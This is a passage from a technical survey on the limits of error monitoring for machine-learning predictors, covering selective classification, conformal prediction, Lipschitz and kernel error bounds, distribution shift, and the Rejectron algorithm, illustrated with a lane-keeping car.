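| The noisy region | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

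A better novelty score can reduce only the ranking term. A score that gives both regions the same value leaves the gap at 0.21, and one that gives the clean region a higher value raises it to 0.40.

Another of Rabanser and Papernot's conclusions does not depend on the faulty theorem. Calibration, which adjusts scores to match observed frequencies, cannot reduce the gap if it preserves the order of the scores. Likewise, if an engineer uses an increasing function to convert novelty scores into error probabilities, the numbers may become more accurate, but the AUROC stays the same. If labels showed that the more novel region was the clean one, the engineer could reverse the order and raise the AUROC from 0.214 to 0.786. No conversion would raise the AUROC if both regions had the same novelty score.

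### What labels add

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best way to abstain when the class probabilities are known. If an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of t, answering with the most probable class has an expected loss of 1 − max p(k|x). Chow's rule therefore minimizes the expected loss by rejecting an input when its most probable class has a probability below 1 − t. No other rule with the same rejection rate makes fewer errors.

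Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate at each t. In the two-region example, the rule rejects everything while t is below 0.02. It accepts the clean region when t reaches 0.02 and the noisy region when t reaches 0.40. Half of the inputs therefore have an error probability of 0.02 and the other half 0.40, so the overall error rate is 21%. This calculation needs no labels for new inputs, but it is only as accurate as the class probabilities. Chow's rule depends on p(y|x), whereas a density-based novelty score depends on p(x), and neither determines the other.

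In practice, a model has to learn the probabilities from labelled data. Rabanser and Papernot recommend, among other methods, a small additional model that uses the network's features to estimate whether a prediction is right. For regression, the additional model can estimate the squared error instead. Such models estimate the total of noise and misfit, which is enough for monitoring. If the engineer knows the two regions, 1,000 labelled examples from each are enough to estimate the error rates of 0.40 and 0.02 with standard errors of about 0.015 and 0.004. These examples must not come from the network's training set, because a network that has memorized its training labels makes almost no errors on them.

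A classifier can be far from the oracle even if no additional model can predict its mistakes better than its own confidence does. Rabanser and Papernot overstate the case when they suggest that such a classifier is close to the oracle. In the coin-flip world, a constant confidence of 50% is accurate and no model can improve on it, but only the ranking term of the gap to the oracle is small. The classifier's selective accuracy is 50% at every coverage, while the oracle's is 100% for coverage up to one half.

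An engineer who has to choose between a larger network and a second sensor needs to know how much of the error is noise. One label per input does not show this, but repeated labels can help. Two independent labels for the same input disagree with probability 2η(1 − η). If D is the average rate of disagreement, the overall Bayes error lies between

(1 − √(1 − 2D))/2 and D.

In the two-region example, with a classifier that has no misfit, D is 26%, so the Bayes error must be between 15% and 26%. Its actual value is 21%. Collecting more labels for each input would narrow the range.

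The repeated labels must vary in the same way as the true label does for a given input. Datasets such as CIFAR-10H, which Rabanser and Papernot recommend for estimating the Bayes error, contain several people's labels for each image, so they measure how much people disagree. If worn paint misleads everyone in the same way, the labels will agree but be wrong.

Physical measurements have a similar problem. By measuring the car's offset ten times at one spot, an engineer can learn about the measuring instrument's error but not about aliasing, because the car is in the same position each time. To learn about aliasing, the engineer would need to see the same image on several occasions, perhaps with the car in different positions, but a detailed camera image practically never recurs.

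### Noise and misfit can look the same

If no image recurs, an estimate of the noise has to combine labels from different images. In *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) proved that no method of estimating this noise, measured as the Bayes error, has a guaranteed rate of convergence without further conditions on the distribution, even if there are only two classes and the inputs are whole numbers.

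Suppose, for example, that there are 10^12 equally likely inputs and 100,000 labelled examples, so the probability that at least one input repeats is only about 0.5%. In one case, a single fair coin toss fixes each input's label permanently, so the Bayes error is 0. In the other, a new toss determines the label each time the input occurs, so the Bayes error is 50%. Unless an input repeats, the training data in both cases are a list of different inputs with random labels. Any estimate of the Bayes error is therefore off by about 25 percentage points or more, on average, in at least one of the cases. More data would eventually produce repeats, but for any amount of data, the same problem arises if there are enough possible inputs.

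The predictor's total error rate is much easier to estimate. In both worlds the predictor is wrong on about half of all new inputs, and 10,000 held-out labels are enough to estimate this rate with a standard error of half a percentage point. The data do not show whether the errors all come from misfit, as in the first world, or all from noise, as in the second.

Misfit is also not guaranteed to shrink at any particular rate as training data grows. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996) explain that some learning rules approach the Bayes error for every distribution, but no rule has a rate that can be specified in advance for all distributions. For regression, Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues found that no estimate of the lowest achievable squared error converges quickly for every distribution (*The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, 2003).

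They also studied estimators for the case where the average label is a Lipschitz function of the input, meaning it changes by at most a constant K times the distance between inputs. Labels of neighbouring inputs can then serve as approximate repeated labels for the same input. If two inputs are a distance r apart, half the expected squared difference between their labels is the average of their noise variances plus at most K²r²/2. In the world with a separate coin toss for each input, the average label has no such regularity.

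### Guarantees for individual inputs

A monitor could give a range for the true label instead of splitting the error. Split conformal prediction does this with labelled examples that the predictor did not train on. It computes the predictor's absolute error on each example and chooses a margin q just large enough to cover the required share of these errors. With 999 examples and a target of 95%, q is the 950th smallest error. It then reports f(x) ± q for each new input. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the examples, the range contains the true label with probability at least 95%, whatever the distribution and the predictor.

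That probability is an average over all inputs. Suppose the car's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres on half of its images and 16 centimetres on the other half. To reach 95% overall, q must be about 26 centimetres. The range then almost always contains the true offset on the first half, but only 90% of the time on the second.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines what stronger guarantees are possible without assumptions about the distribution. The strongest would require 95% coverage at every individual input. Earlier results by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman, restated in the paper, show that any method with this guarantee produces ranges of infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability on its own.

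The reason is that, for any image x and any possible offset y₀, we can change the labelling rule so that the true offset is y₀ for all images very close to x. If the neighbourhood is small enough, the training set almost certainly contains nothing from it, so the method's output at x is almost always the same as before. Yet the guarantee now requires the range at x to contain y₀ with probability at least 95%. This applies to every possible y₀, so the expected length of the range must be at least 95% of the full span of possible offsets.

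If offsets can vary from 2 metres left to 2 metres right, the expected length of the range is at least 3.8 metres. Certifying that the estimate is within 20 centimetres of the truth means giving a range only 0.4 metres long, which a method with the guarantee could do for a given image at most about 6% of the time. There are finitely many digital images, so some must have positive probability, but this makes little difference if no image in the training data ever recurs.

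A weaker guarantee would require 95% coverage, on average, within every group that contains at least a share δ of the inputs. Raising the overall target to 1 − 0.05·δ achieves this, which means a target of 99.5% for groups of 10% or more. Barber and colleagues prove that essentially nothing better is possible when no single input has positive probability. They describe the resulting ranges as extremely wide, but how much the ranges widen depends on the noise. If the noise is normal with constant spread, they become 43% wider for groups of at least 10% and 78% wider for groups of at least 1%. Noise with frequent extreme values would make them much wider.

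*Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) shows that, without assumptions about the distribution, estimating the median label for a given input is as hard as predicting the label itself. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for the mean. For the car, this means one cannot certify a small bias at a particular image more precisely than one can predict the offset there.

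An engineer can get useful guarantees by restricting the groups. With a fixed division into, say, day, night and rain, a conformal method can guarantee 95% coverage within each group. For larger collections of overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues propose finding all sufficiently large groups that contain the new input and using the widest range that any of them requires. These ranges are close to the best of this form if the collection's VC dimension is well below δn/log²(n), where n is the number of held-out examples.

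A natural collection of groups for a monitor is all balls in input space, each containing images similar to some central image. For 32-by-32 colour images, this collection has a VC dimension of 3,073. With up to 1,535 training examples, a slightly stronger form of the guarantee is no easier to achieve for this collection than for all possible groups. With δ = 0.1, δn/log²(n) reaches ten times the VC dimension at about 100 million held-out examples.

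## Error bounds that follow from smoothness and distance

Without assumptions, guarantees for individual inputs are wide because the true offset could jump between two almost identical images. If the offset can change only gradually between similar images, each training image limits what the true offset can be for images like it. Distance from the training data is then a novelty score with a proven link to error.

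### The basic bound

Suppose every image x determines a true offset f*(x), and let f(x) be the network's estimate. Let both functions be Lipschitz, so that each changes by at most a constant times the distance between two inputs, and call the constants L* for f* and L for f. Take a training image x_i at distance d from x, on which the network's error is e_i. The route from f(x) to f*(x) by way of the training image has three steps:

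|f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x_i)| + |f(x_i) − f*(x_i)| + |f*(x_i) − f*(x)|
≤ L·d + e_i + L*·d.

The error at x is therefore at most e_i + (L* + L)·d. This holds for every training image, so a monitor can use the one that gives the smallest bound. That is often the nearest image, but a slightly more distant one with a smaller error may give a tighter bound.

Suppose the lane-keeping car has a looser contract than before, which tolerates an error of 0.5 metres. If the training error is at most 0.2 metres and both constants are 0.1 metres per unit of distance, the bound is 0.2 + 0.2·d, which reaches 0.5 at a distance of 1.5. A monitor that raises an alarm at distances beyond 1.5 will never miss a violation of the contract. If the recorded offsets may be wrong by 0.15 metres, a measured training error of 0.2 could be 0.35, and the alarm distance halves to 0.75.

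A large distance removes the guarantee of a small error, but it doesn't mean the error is large. At a distance of 4, the error could be anything from 0 to the bound of 1 metre. If the network happened to equal f* everywhere, it would have no error at any distance, and every alarm from this monitor would be false.

Smoothness also limits the argument from two worlds with the same data. If two labelling rules agree on a training image and both have the constant L*, they can differ by at most 2L*·d at distance d from that image. In the ploughed snow example, the true offsets in the two worlds differed by 0.5 metres. With L* = 0.1, this is possible only if the snowy image is at least 2.5 units from every training image. The example of odd- and even-numbered points required neighbouring points to have opposite labels, which a moderate L* rules out.

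A monitor that also uses the estimate f(x) and the training labels does not need L. Suppose an image lies one unit from a training image whose true offset is 0. If L* = 0.1, the new image's true offset must lie between −0.1 and 0.1 metres. An estimate of 0.05 metres is then wrong by at most 0.15 metres, and an estimate of 0.8 metres is wrong by at least 0.7 metres. A known L* can therefore sometimes prove an error, but the proof depends on the estimate and the label, since the distance is the same in both cases.

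If an image fits several offsets, as on the worn road, no single f*(x) exists. The bound can then apply to the average offset for each image, but it limits error from misfit and not from noise.

### The constants have to come from somewhere

An engineer can calculate a safe value of L from the network's weights by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch distances. This value may be far too large. Ten layers that each stretch distances by at most 2 give an L of 1,024, even if the whole network never stretches distances by nearly that much.

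L* is harder to determine because it describes the world. Exact data can show that a proposed L* is too small, but no finite dataset can show that it is large enough. If training inputs lie one unit apart along a line and all have a true offset of 0, the offset could still rise to 0.6 metres and fall back within a stretch 0.4 units wide between two of them, which requires an L* of 3. Noise makes the data even less informative. If two images 0.01 units apart have labels each uncertain by 0.15 metres, the apparent slope between them can reach 30 even when the true offsets are equal.

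In *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025) start from the case in which f and f* have the same constant, and call the resulting bound trivial. Their formula leaves out the network's training error, so it holds only if the network reproduces the recorded labels exactly. They acknowledge that the guarantee needs a valid L* and that in practice they estimate it from the training data. For the car, if L* is estimated as 0.1 but is really 0.3, the error at the alarm distance of 1.5 can be as large as 0.2 + 0.4·1.5 = 0.8 metres.

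Stronger smoothness gives a tighter bound. Suppose the second derivative of f* never exceeds M in size, and the predictor draws a straight line between exact labels at two neighbouring training inputs a and b. At a point x between them, its error is at most

(M/2)·|x − a|·|x − b|.

With M = 0.1 and a spacing of 1, the largest possible error is 0.0125 metres, compared with 0.1 from the basic bound. Halving the spacing divides this error by four instead of two. Ataei and colleagues use the general version of this result in networks built partly from splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. The result requires training inputs on both sides of x and assumes a limit on a higher derivative instead of assuming L*.

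### Kernels and Gaussian processes

The basic bound uses one training input at a time, while kernel methods combine all of them. A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs, for example as exp(−d²/2) for inputs a distance d apart. Each kernel defines a family of functions and a norm, which is larger for functions that have larger values or change more between similar inputs.

Suppose f* belongs to this family and has a norm of at most B. Let f be the function of smallest norm that matches the training labels exactly. By a standard result in approximation theory,

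|f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ B·P(x), where P(x)² = k(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k.

Here k is the list of similarities between x and the training inputs, and K is the table of similarities among the training inputs. P, the power function, is also the standard deviation of a Gaussian process after training on exact labels. The Gaussian process models f* as random and uses these similarities as covariances.

The proof uses the fact that the estimate f(x) is a weighted sum of the training labels. In a kernel's family, evaluating a function at x is the same as taking its inner product with k(x, ·). The error is therefore the inner product of f* with the part of k(x, ·) that the weighted sum fails to reproduce. Since f* has norm at most B and that part has norm P(x), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the error by B·P(x).

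With one training input at distance d, the example kernel gives P = √(1 − exp(−d²)), which is 0.47 at d = 0.5 and 0.80 at d = 1. If offsets are in metres and B is 1, the bound reaches the contract's 0.5 metres at d = 0.54. If the first input is at d = 0.5, adding a second at the same distance on the opposite side of x lowers P from 0.47 to 0.17. A second input with the same distance and training error would not change the basic bound.

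Once the kernel is fixed, P(x) depends only on the inputs, so it is a novelty score in the strict sense. The labelling rule affects the bound only through B, which, like L*, cannot be verified from finite data.

With noisy labels, f becomes the Gaussian process's average prediction. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and independent of the inputs and of the other labels. Replace K by K + σ²I in the formula, where I is the identity matrix, and call the resulting standard deviation s(x). For an input chosen in advance, the error is then at most

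(B + 1.96)·s(x)

with a probability of at least 95%. The first part covers what the training inputs leave undetermined and the second covers the noise. A guarantee for all inputs at once needs a larger multiplier than 1.96. Even at the position of a single training input, noise of 0.15 metres leaves s at about 0.15, so for B = 1 the bound there is 0.44 metres.

### Averaging nearby labels

In *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, Dean and Recht (2020) proved a related bound for a camera that guides a vehicle. They assume that each position produces one image and that no two positions produce the same image, which excludes aliasing. During training, a second sensor with bounded noise records the vehicle's position. For a new image, their predictor averages the recorded positions of all training images within a distance γ, giving more weight to closer images.

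Let S_w be the total weight of those images, with a weight of at most 1 for each, and let the noise lie between −σ and σ. For a position with one coordinate and S_w of at least 1, the error is at most

γ·L* + 2σ·√(log(√(2·S_w)/δ)/S_w)

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The published formula has only about half of the second term, because its proof treats the noise as half as variable as the stated range allows.

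The first term covers the change in true position between the new image and its neighbours, and the second covers the noise that remains after averaging. With γ = 1, L* = 0.1, σ = 0.15 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.23 metres for a total weight of 25, 0.17 for 100 and 0.14 for 400. A smaller γ would reduce the first term, but fewer training images would then fall within range, and if none do, there is no bound. Averaging reduces only errors that vary between labels, so a constant survey error of 15 centimetres would shift the average by 15 centimetres however many images it included.

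Dean and Recht also show why control needs an error bound at every input. They construct an unstable system whose perception is perfect within a known range except at a single position. A suitable sequence of targets leads the system to that position, where the wrong estimate lets it leave the range and diverge. The average error over the range is still zero, because a single point has zero probability under a continuous distribution.

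Tests of the predictor used a driving simulator and 2,000 training images. A simulated drone with a downward-facing camera followed a path inside the sampled area but lost control on a path that led outside it. A simulated car failed on a path through well-sampled positions because the training data covered too few headings there. A mapping system that kept adding new images to its database completed the same route.

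### Keeping the car near its training data

In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) design the controller to keep the car from reaching unfamiliar places, whereas a monitor reacts after the car has reached one. They measure distance between states, such as positions and velocities, instead of between images. A monitor could not compute this distance exactly because it has no access to the true state, but a designer can use it in a proof before the car drives.

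They assume that within a certain radius of each training state, the perception error grows by at most S for each unit of distance. S can be much smaller than the sum of two Lipschitz constants, because the estimate and the true offset often change together. Let R₀ be the largest training error, D the car's greatest distance from its training states and E its greatest perception error. Then

E ≤ R₀ + S·D.

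Perception errors also push the car off course. Let D₀ be its greatest distance from the training states if perception were perfect, and φ the controller's sensitivity, meaning the largest deviation that errors of size 1 can cause. Then

D ≤ D₀ + φ·E.

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

E ≤ (R₀ + S·D₀)/(1 − S·φ),

provided that S·φ is less than 1. (In the theorem as printed, the factor S before D₀ is missing, although the steps of the proof produce it. The printed bound is too small if S exceeds 1.)

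Suppose R₀ is 0.2 metres, D₀ is 0.5 metres, S is 0.2 and φ is 2. The error then never exceeds 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 metres, and the car stays within 1.5 metres of its training states, provided the assumption about S holds out to that distance. If φ were 5, there would be no bound, because each metre of error could move the car 5 metres further from its training data, which could add another metre of error. Dean and colleagues prove that for some systems, an error function with slope S does make the car unstable once φ reaches 1/S.

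They estimate S by sampling densely around each training state and taking the steepest slope they observe, Ŝ. To turn this into an upper bound they need a Lipschitz constant L_e for the error function and a minimum distance τ at which the steepest slope occurs. With a grid that leaves no state further than ε from a sample,

S ≤ Ŝ·(1 + ε/τ) + L_e·ε/τ.

If Ŝ = 0.1, L_e = 0.3 and ε = τ/10, the bound is 0.14. The bound still depends on the assumed constant L_e, but less than it would without the data.

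In simulated driving with dashboard images, Dean and colleagues compared controllers designed with and without this condition over 200 runs. The ordinary controllers drifted away from the training data until perception failed, while the robust ones stayed close. But the main theorem assumes that the state alone determines the image. If fog appears while the car is exactly on a training path, D is still 0 but the error can be large.

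Other researchers use local error bounds in control barrier functions, which describe a safe region and the control commands that keep a system inside it. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) motivates its error bound with the same kind of local averaging. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) points out that this approach protects against static, bounded perception errors, and aims for a controller that adapts when measurements are out of distribution.

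In *VISION-SLS*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) consider Lipschitz-type bounds rigorous but typically too conservative or too irregular for planning. They instead fit a polynomial function of the state that lies above nearly all the perception errors in the calibration data. The planner can then steer towards places where perception is more accurate. In simulated driving, 12 of 750 runs violated a safety constraint, compared with 49 for a controller planned as if perception were perfect. None of the 12 violations would have occurred if the error bound and the method's other assumptions had held. Leeman and colleagues say that the fitted bound is most reliable near the calibration data and needs new calibration in a new environment.

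A smooth familiarity score can guide a robot without bounding prediction error. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) multiplies a visibility score by a familiarity score, which comes from the Mahalanobis distance between image features. The paper proves that the product is Lipschitz continuous in the robot's position and orientation, which its recovery controllers require. This limits how fast the product changes as the robot moves, but a bound on prediction error would need a separate assumption about how the error changes.

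### The price in images, and the choice of distance

An engineer can guarantee a small error everywhere only by placing a training input near every possible input. Consider a cube with sides of length 1 in d dimensions, and measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. If a training input covers everything within 0.05 of it, it covers a cube with sides of 0.1, so covering the whole cube takes 10^d inputs. This is 100 in two dimensions and a million in six. For the 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image, it is 10^3072. For the detector that accepts balls around its training examples, the number of examples needed to cover the cube grows in the same way.

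Dean and colleagues avoid a dependence on the number of pixels by working with a car's state, which has only a few coordinates. But sun angle, rain, worn paint and traffic would each add a coordinate if the guarantee had to include them, making six with offset and heading. Even when the images depend only on the state, the number of training images needed rises quickly with the number of coordinates. In Dean and Recht's main result, the bound on the extra control cost shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(p+4)), where T is the number of training images and p the number of measured coordinates. Halving the bound takes 32 times as many images for one coordinate and 1,024 times as many for six.

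The distance also has to match the task, and pixel distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values, matches it badly. Suppose a colour image of 512 by 256 pixels, with values from 0 to 255, shows a vertical lane line 10 pixels wide that differs from the uniform road around it by 150 levels. Moving the line sideways by either 10 or 100 pixels changes 20 columns of the image, so the distance is about 18,600 in both cases. Brightening the whole image by 30 levels gives a distance of about 18,800, although the line stays in the same place.

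Suppose each pixel corresponds to a centimetre on the road. The 100-pixel move then changes the true offset by a metre over a distance of 18,600, so L* must be at least 0.000054 metres per unit. If L is equally large, the 0.3-metre gap between the training error and the contract allows a distance of about 2,800. Brightening the image by five levels moves it farther than that, so a passing cloud would set off the alarm unless the training data contained the same scene in similar light.

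Dean and Recht used pixel distance in their experiments. For the drone, they averaged over training images within a distance of 25,000. Two images of 300 by 400 pixels are about that far apart if every colour value differs by 42 levels. They also tried measuring distance after blurring, after edge detection and between the features of a pretrained network, but saw no benefit.

### When features merge different inputs

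Engineers often measure distance between a network's internal features instead of between pixels, hoping to remove irrelevant differences such as brightness, but this can also remove relevant ones. The basic bound holds in feature space only if the true offset changes gradually as a function of the features, which requires two images with the same features to have the same true offset.

Suppose every lane line in the training data is white, and the network has learned to ignore yellow. At roadworks, temporary yellow lines mark a lane 0.8 metres to the left of the old white one. The network computes the same features for this image as for a training image of the old lane, so the distance between them is 0 and the apparent error bound is the training error of 0.2 metres. The actual error is at least 0.6 metres. No finite L* can hold for the true offset in this feature space, because the offset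 differs by 0.8 metres between two inputs at distance 0.

Researchers call such merging feature collapse. It follows naturally from training, since a network has no reason to preserve a difference that never affected a training label. Distance-preserving training tries to prevent it by requiring

a·‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ b·‖x − x′‖

for all inputs x and x′, where φ(x) denotes the features and a and b are positive constants. The upper limit keeps similar inputs together and the lower limit keeps different inputs apart.

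The best-known example is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which places an approximate Gaussian process on top of a network's features. Spectral normalization scales down a layer's weights whenever the layer could stretch distances by more than a set factor. This limits only stretching, so a layer can still shrink the distance between different inputs to zero. For example, a layer that keeps the first coordinate and deletes the second never stretches any distance, but it gives the same output for all inputs that differ only in the second coordinate.

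The lower limit comes from the network's structure. A residual layer maps its input x to x + g(x). If g has a Lipschitz constant c below 1, the layer multiplies every distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. With c = 0.5, ten such layers can shrink a distance to about a thousandth or stretch it by a factor of 58. In the worst case, an L* of 0.1 metres per unit of input distance becomes about 100 metres per unit of feature distance. The guarantee still holds, but an alarm distance based on it would be very small.

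The lower limit also cannot hold for all inputs if the features have fewer dimensions than the images, because a continuous function from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one must map some different points to the same point. It could hold for the images that occur in practice if they lie near a surface of low enough dimension. Even then, layers that preserve pixel distance also preserve its faults, including the large distance between images of the same road in sun and in shade.

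The Gaussian process approximation can also make uncertainty estimates unreliable. Ataei and colleagues report that SNGP's uncertainty may shrink to zero as the training set grows. A related method, DUE, summarizes the training data with a limited number of representative points, and its uncertainty estimates can be poor in parts of feature space that these points do not cover.

K-DAREK gives each input coordinate a small network with a controlled Lipschitz constant, adds up the resulting features and passes them through splines. In a simulated task of avoiding other agents, it lowered the average collision rate from 1.8% to 1.1%. But its error bound can fail even if L* is correct, because the formula compares each coordinate with the nearest value of that coordinate among the reference points from the training data, and these values may come from different points.

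Suppose all training inputs lie on the diagonal of a square and have the label 0, and the reference points include both ends, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The network has learned to use only the first coordinate and outputs 0 everywhere. At the input (0, 1), the first coordinate matches one reference point, the second matches another, and the features equal those of (0, 0). The formula therefore gives an error bound of 0. But if the true value is 0.1 times the distance from the diagonal, L* is 0.1 as assumed, and the error at (0, 1) is about 0.07. The bound also needs the assumption that the true function is built from parts that match those of the network.

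Ataei and colleagues also measure how often a method's uncertainty rises as an input moves away from its nearest training input. A method can score 100% on this test and still give bounds that are too small, because the test checks only the direction of change.

### Confidence far from the data

A classifier's confidence need not fall with distance. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) studied classifiers with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each one, every class score is a linear function of the input. If one coordinate keeps growing, the input eventually enters a region it never leaves, where each class score changes at a constant rate.

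The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, and the first score exceeds the second by 0.5 + 0.8t when the coordinate has grown by t. The confidence is 62% at t = 0, 98.9% at t = 5 and 99.98% at t = 10. Ulmer and Cinà prove that the confidence approaches 100% if no two classes have scores that change at the same rate and the network's weights meet a further condition. If the two rates in the example were equal, the confidence would stay at 62%.

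Their main theorem states that four uncertainty measures approach fixed values in this limit: the maximum softmax probability, the entropy of the average prediction, and two measures of disagreement among several networks. They assume that every class score depends on every coordinate in the final region. The theorem doesn't need this assumption, because the softmax of scores that change at constant rates always approaches a limit. The assumption is also too weak to support the stronger claim in their proof, that small changes in any coordinate eventually stop affecting the probabilities. For example, the scores x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂ differ by x₂, so x₂ affects the probabilities just as much however large x₁ becomes.

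Uncertainty can be constant and still high. If two networks each become certain of a different class, their average prediction is 50% for each class, the highest uncertainty possible. In experiments with two-dimensional synthetic data, Ulmer and Cinà found wide regions of constant uncertainty for single networks and ordinary ensembles. The effect was weaker for an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ.

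The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit. Pixel values cannot exceed 255, so it does not establish how confident a network will be on a foggy photograph. High confidence far from the data can also be justified. If the true boundary between two classes is a straight line and the network has learned it exactly, its predictions remain correct at any distance.

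## Error guarantees from a known class of labelling rules or a bounded shift

An error rate measured on familiar inputs can limit the error rate on new ones without any smoothness assumption, as long as the labelling rule stays the same and no input becomes much more common. Write P for the training distribution and Q for the new one, and suppose that Q(x) ≤ B·P(x) for every input x. Let e(x) again be the probability that the prediction for x is wrong. Then

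error rate under Q = Σ Q(x)·e(x) ≤ B·Σ P(x)·e(x) = B·(error rate under P).

If B is 20, a predictor that errs on 1% of familiar inputs errs on at most 20% of new ones. The error can reach this bound. Suppose 5% of a car's training images show night, and the car then drives only at night on the same roads. Each night image becomes 20 times as common. If all the errors were on night images, the car's predictor was already wrong on one night image in five, so it now errs on 20% of its inputs. The argument also holds when labels are noisy, because e(x) includes that noise.

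### When no finite B exists

If training images could never contain snow, P(x) is zero for a snowy image. Once such images occur, Q(x) is positive and no finite B satisfies the inequality. The error rate under P gives no information about errors on these images, because they contribute nothing to it.

B can also be infinite when the supports are the same. If the inputs follow a normal distribution with variance 1 whose mean moves from 0 to 1, the ratio Q(x)/P(x) is exp(x − 0.5), which grows without limit as x increases. With many features, B can be finite but too large to be useful. If the values of 100 independent features each become at most 10% more common, B can be as large as 1.1^100, or about 13,800.

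A gentler version of the bound tolerates some inputs with a high ratio. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, measure the excess of Q over k times P:

D_k = Σ max(Q(x) − k·P(x), 0).

Since Q(x) is at most k·P(x) plus this excess, the error rate under Q is at most k times the error rate under P, plus D_k. For the normal distribution whose mean moves from 0 to 1, k = 6.2 gives an excess of about 3.0%, so an error rate of 1% under P can rise to at most 9.2% under Q. If snow makes up 3% of the new images, D_k is at least 3% however large k is, so the bound in effect counts every snowy image as an error.

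### Inputs on which the fitting rules disagree

A designer who knows the form of the labelling rule can sometimes be certain of labels far outside the training support. Suppose the true rule gives label 0 to numbers below some threshold and label 1 to all others. The training inputs lie between 0 and 1, with none between 0.4 and 0.6. Those up to 0.4 have label 0, and those from 0.6 have label 1. Any threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 fits these data, so the label of 0.5 is undetermined, but the label of 5.0 must be 1 because 5.0 is above every threshold that fits.

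The input 0.5 is 0.1 away from the nearest training inputs, and 5.0 is about 4 away. A novelty score based on distance would therefore be much higher for 5.0, whose label is settled, than for 0.5, whose label is undetermined.

The disagreement region is the set of inputs on which rules in the assumed class that fit the training data give different labels. If the labels contain no noise and the true rule belongs to that class, a classifier that answers only outside this region never makes a mistake. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied how much coverage such a classifier must give up. Threshold rules give up little coverage. With 1,000 training inputs drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1, the gap between the nearest inputs with opposite labels has an average width of about 0.002, so the classifier abstains on about 0.2% of new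 inputs from the same distribution.

For other classes, the disagreement region can include nearly every input. Suppose the rule gives label 1 inside a single interval and 0 outside it, and all the training labels are 0. Any input outside the training set could lie in a tiny interval that contains no training inputs, so its label is undetermined. Kalai and Kanade warn that abstaining on every undetermined input can mean abstaining on every test input, even when P and Q are the same.

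*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) describes a similar failure in many dimensions. Suppose the inputs follow a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions, and the label is 1 beyond a flat boundary 10 units from the centre, in an unknown direction, and 0 elsewhere. Any two such rules disagree on fewer than one input in 10^21. Yet nearly half of all inputs lie more than 10 units from the centre, and each of these is beyond the boundary for some directions and not for others. A classifier that always answered 0 would almost never err on inputs from this distribution, but one that abstained wherever any two possible rules disagree would abstain on nearly half of them.

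The order in which inputs arrive also matters. In "knows what it knows" learning, which Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues discuss as related work in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), inputs arrive one at a time in an arbitrary sequence. The learner must predict each label correctly or abstain, and it gets feedback after each input. Goldwasser and colleagues note that even intervals on a line are impossible to learn in such settings. An opponent can always choose the next input from the gap between points known to have different labels. Each answer narrows the gap without closing it, so the learner abstains forever.

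### Rejecting inputs after seeing the new data

Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by giving the learner a collection of unlabelled inputs from the new distribution in advance. They call their model PQ learning, after the two distributions. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q, and returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it. The labelling rule belongs to a known class and is the same for both distributions, but P and Q are otherwise arbitrary. With high probability, two rates must be small:

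- the share of inputs from Q that the classifier answers wrongly, and
- the share of inputs from P that it rejects.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that fits all the labelled examples.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on every training input, find the one that disagrees with h on the most new inputs not yet rejected.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of all the new inputs, reject every input on which they disagree, including future ones, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

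In the threshold example, let h place the threshold at 0.5 and let ε be 5%. Of 1,000 new inputs, 300 lie between 0.4 and 0.5, and 20 lie between 0.5 and 0.6. A threshold just above 0.4 also fits the training data but disagrees with h on the 300 inputs, so Rejectron rejects everything between 0.4 and 0.5. The remaining alternatives disagree with h on at most 20 inputs, or 2%, which is below ε, so the algorithm stops. It accepts 5.0, and it also accepts 0.55, even though the training data don't determine the label there, because at most 2% of the new inputs could be wrong as a result.

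In the proof, the true rule is always a candidate in step 2 because it fits the training data. If unrejected inputs that h mislabels made up more than a share ε of the new inputs, the true rule would disagree with h on them and the algorithm would continue. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the new inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Because Rejectron never rejects a training input, it can reject only a few fresh inputs from P if the class is simple enough.

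For a class of VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues set

ε = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n

and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate under Q is at most 2ε and the rejection rate under P at most ε. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, so with n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05 the two limits are 6.3% and 3.2%. Linear classifiers for 32-by-32 colour images have a VC dimension of 3,073. To bring the limits down to 10% and 5%, the theorem needs about 195 million labelled images and as many unlabelled ones. No other algorithm could improve much on this in general, since Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes the sum of the two rates is at least a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled inputs.

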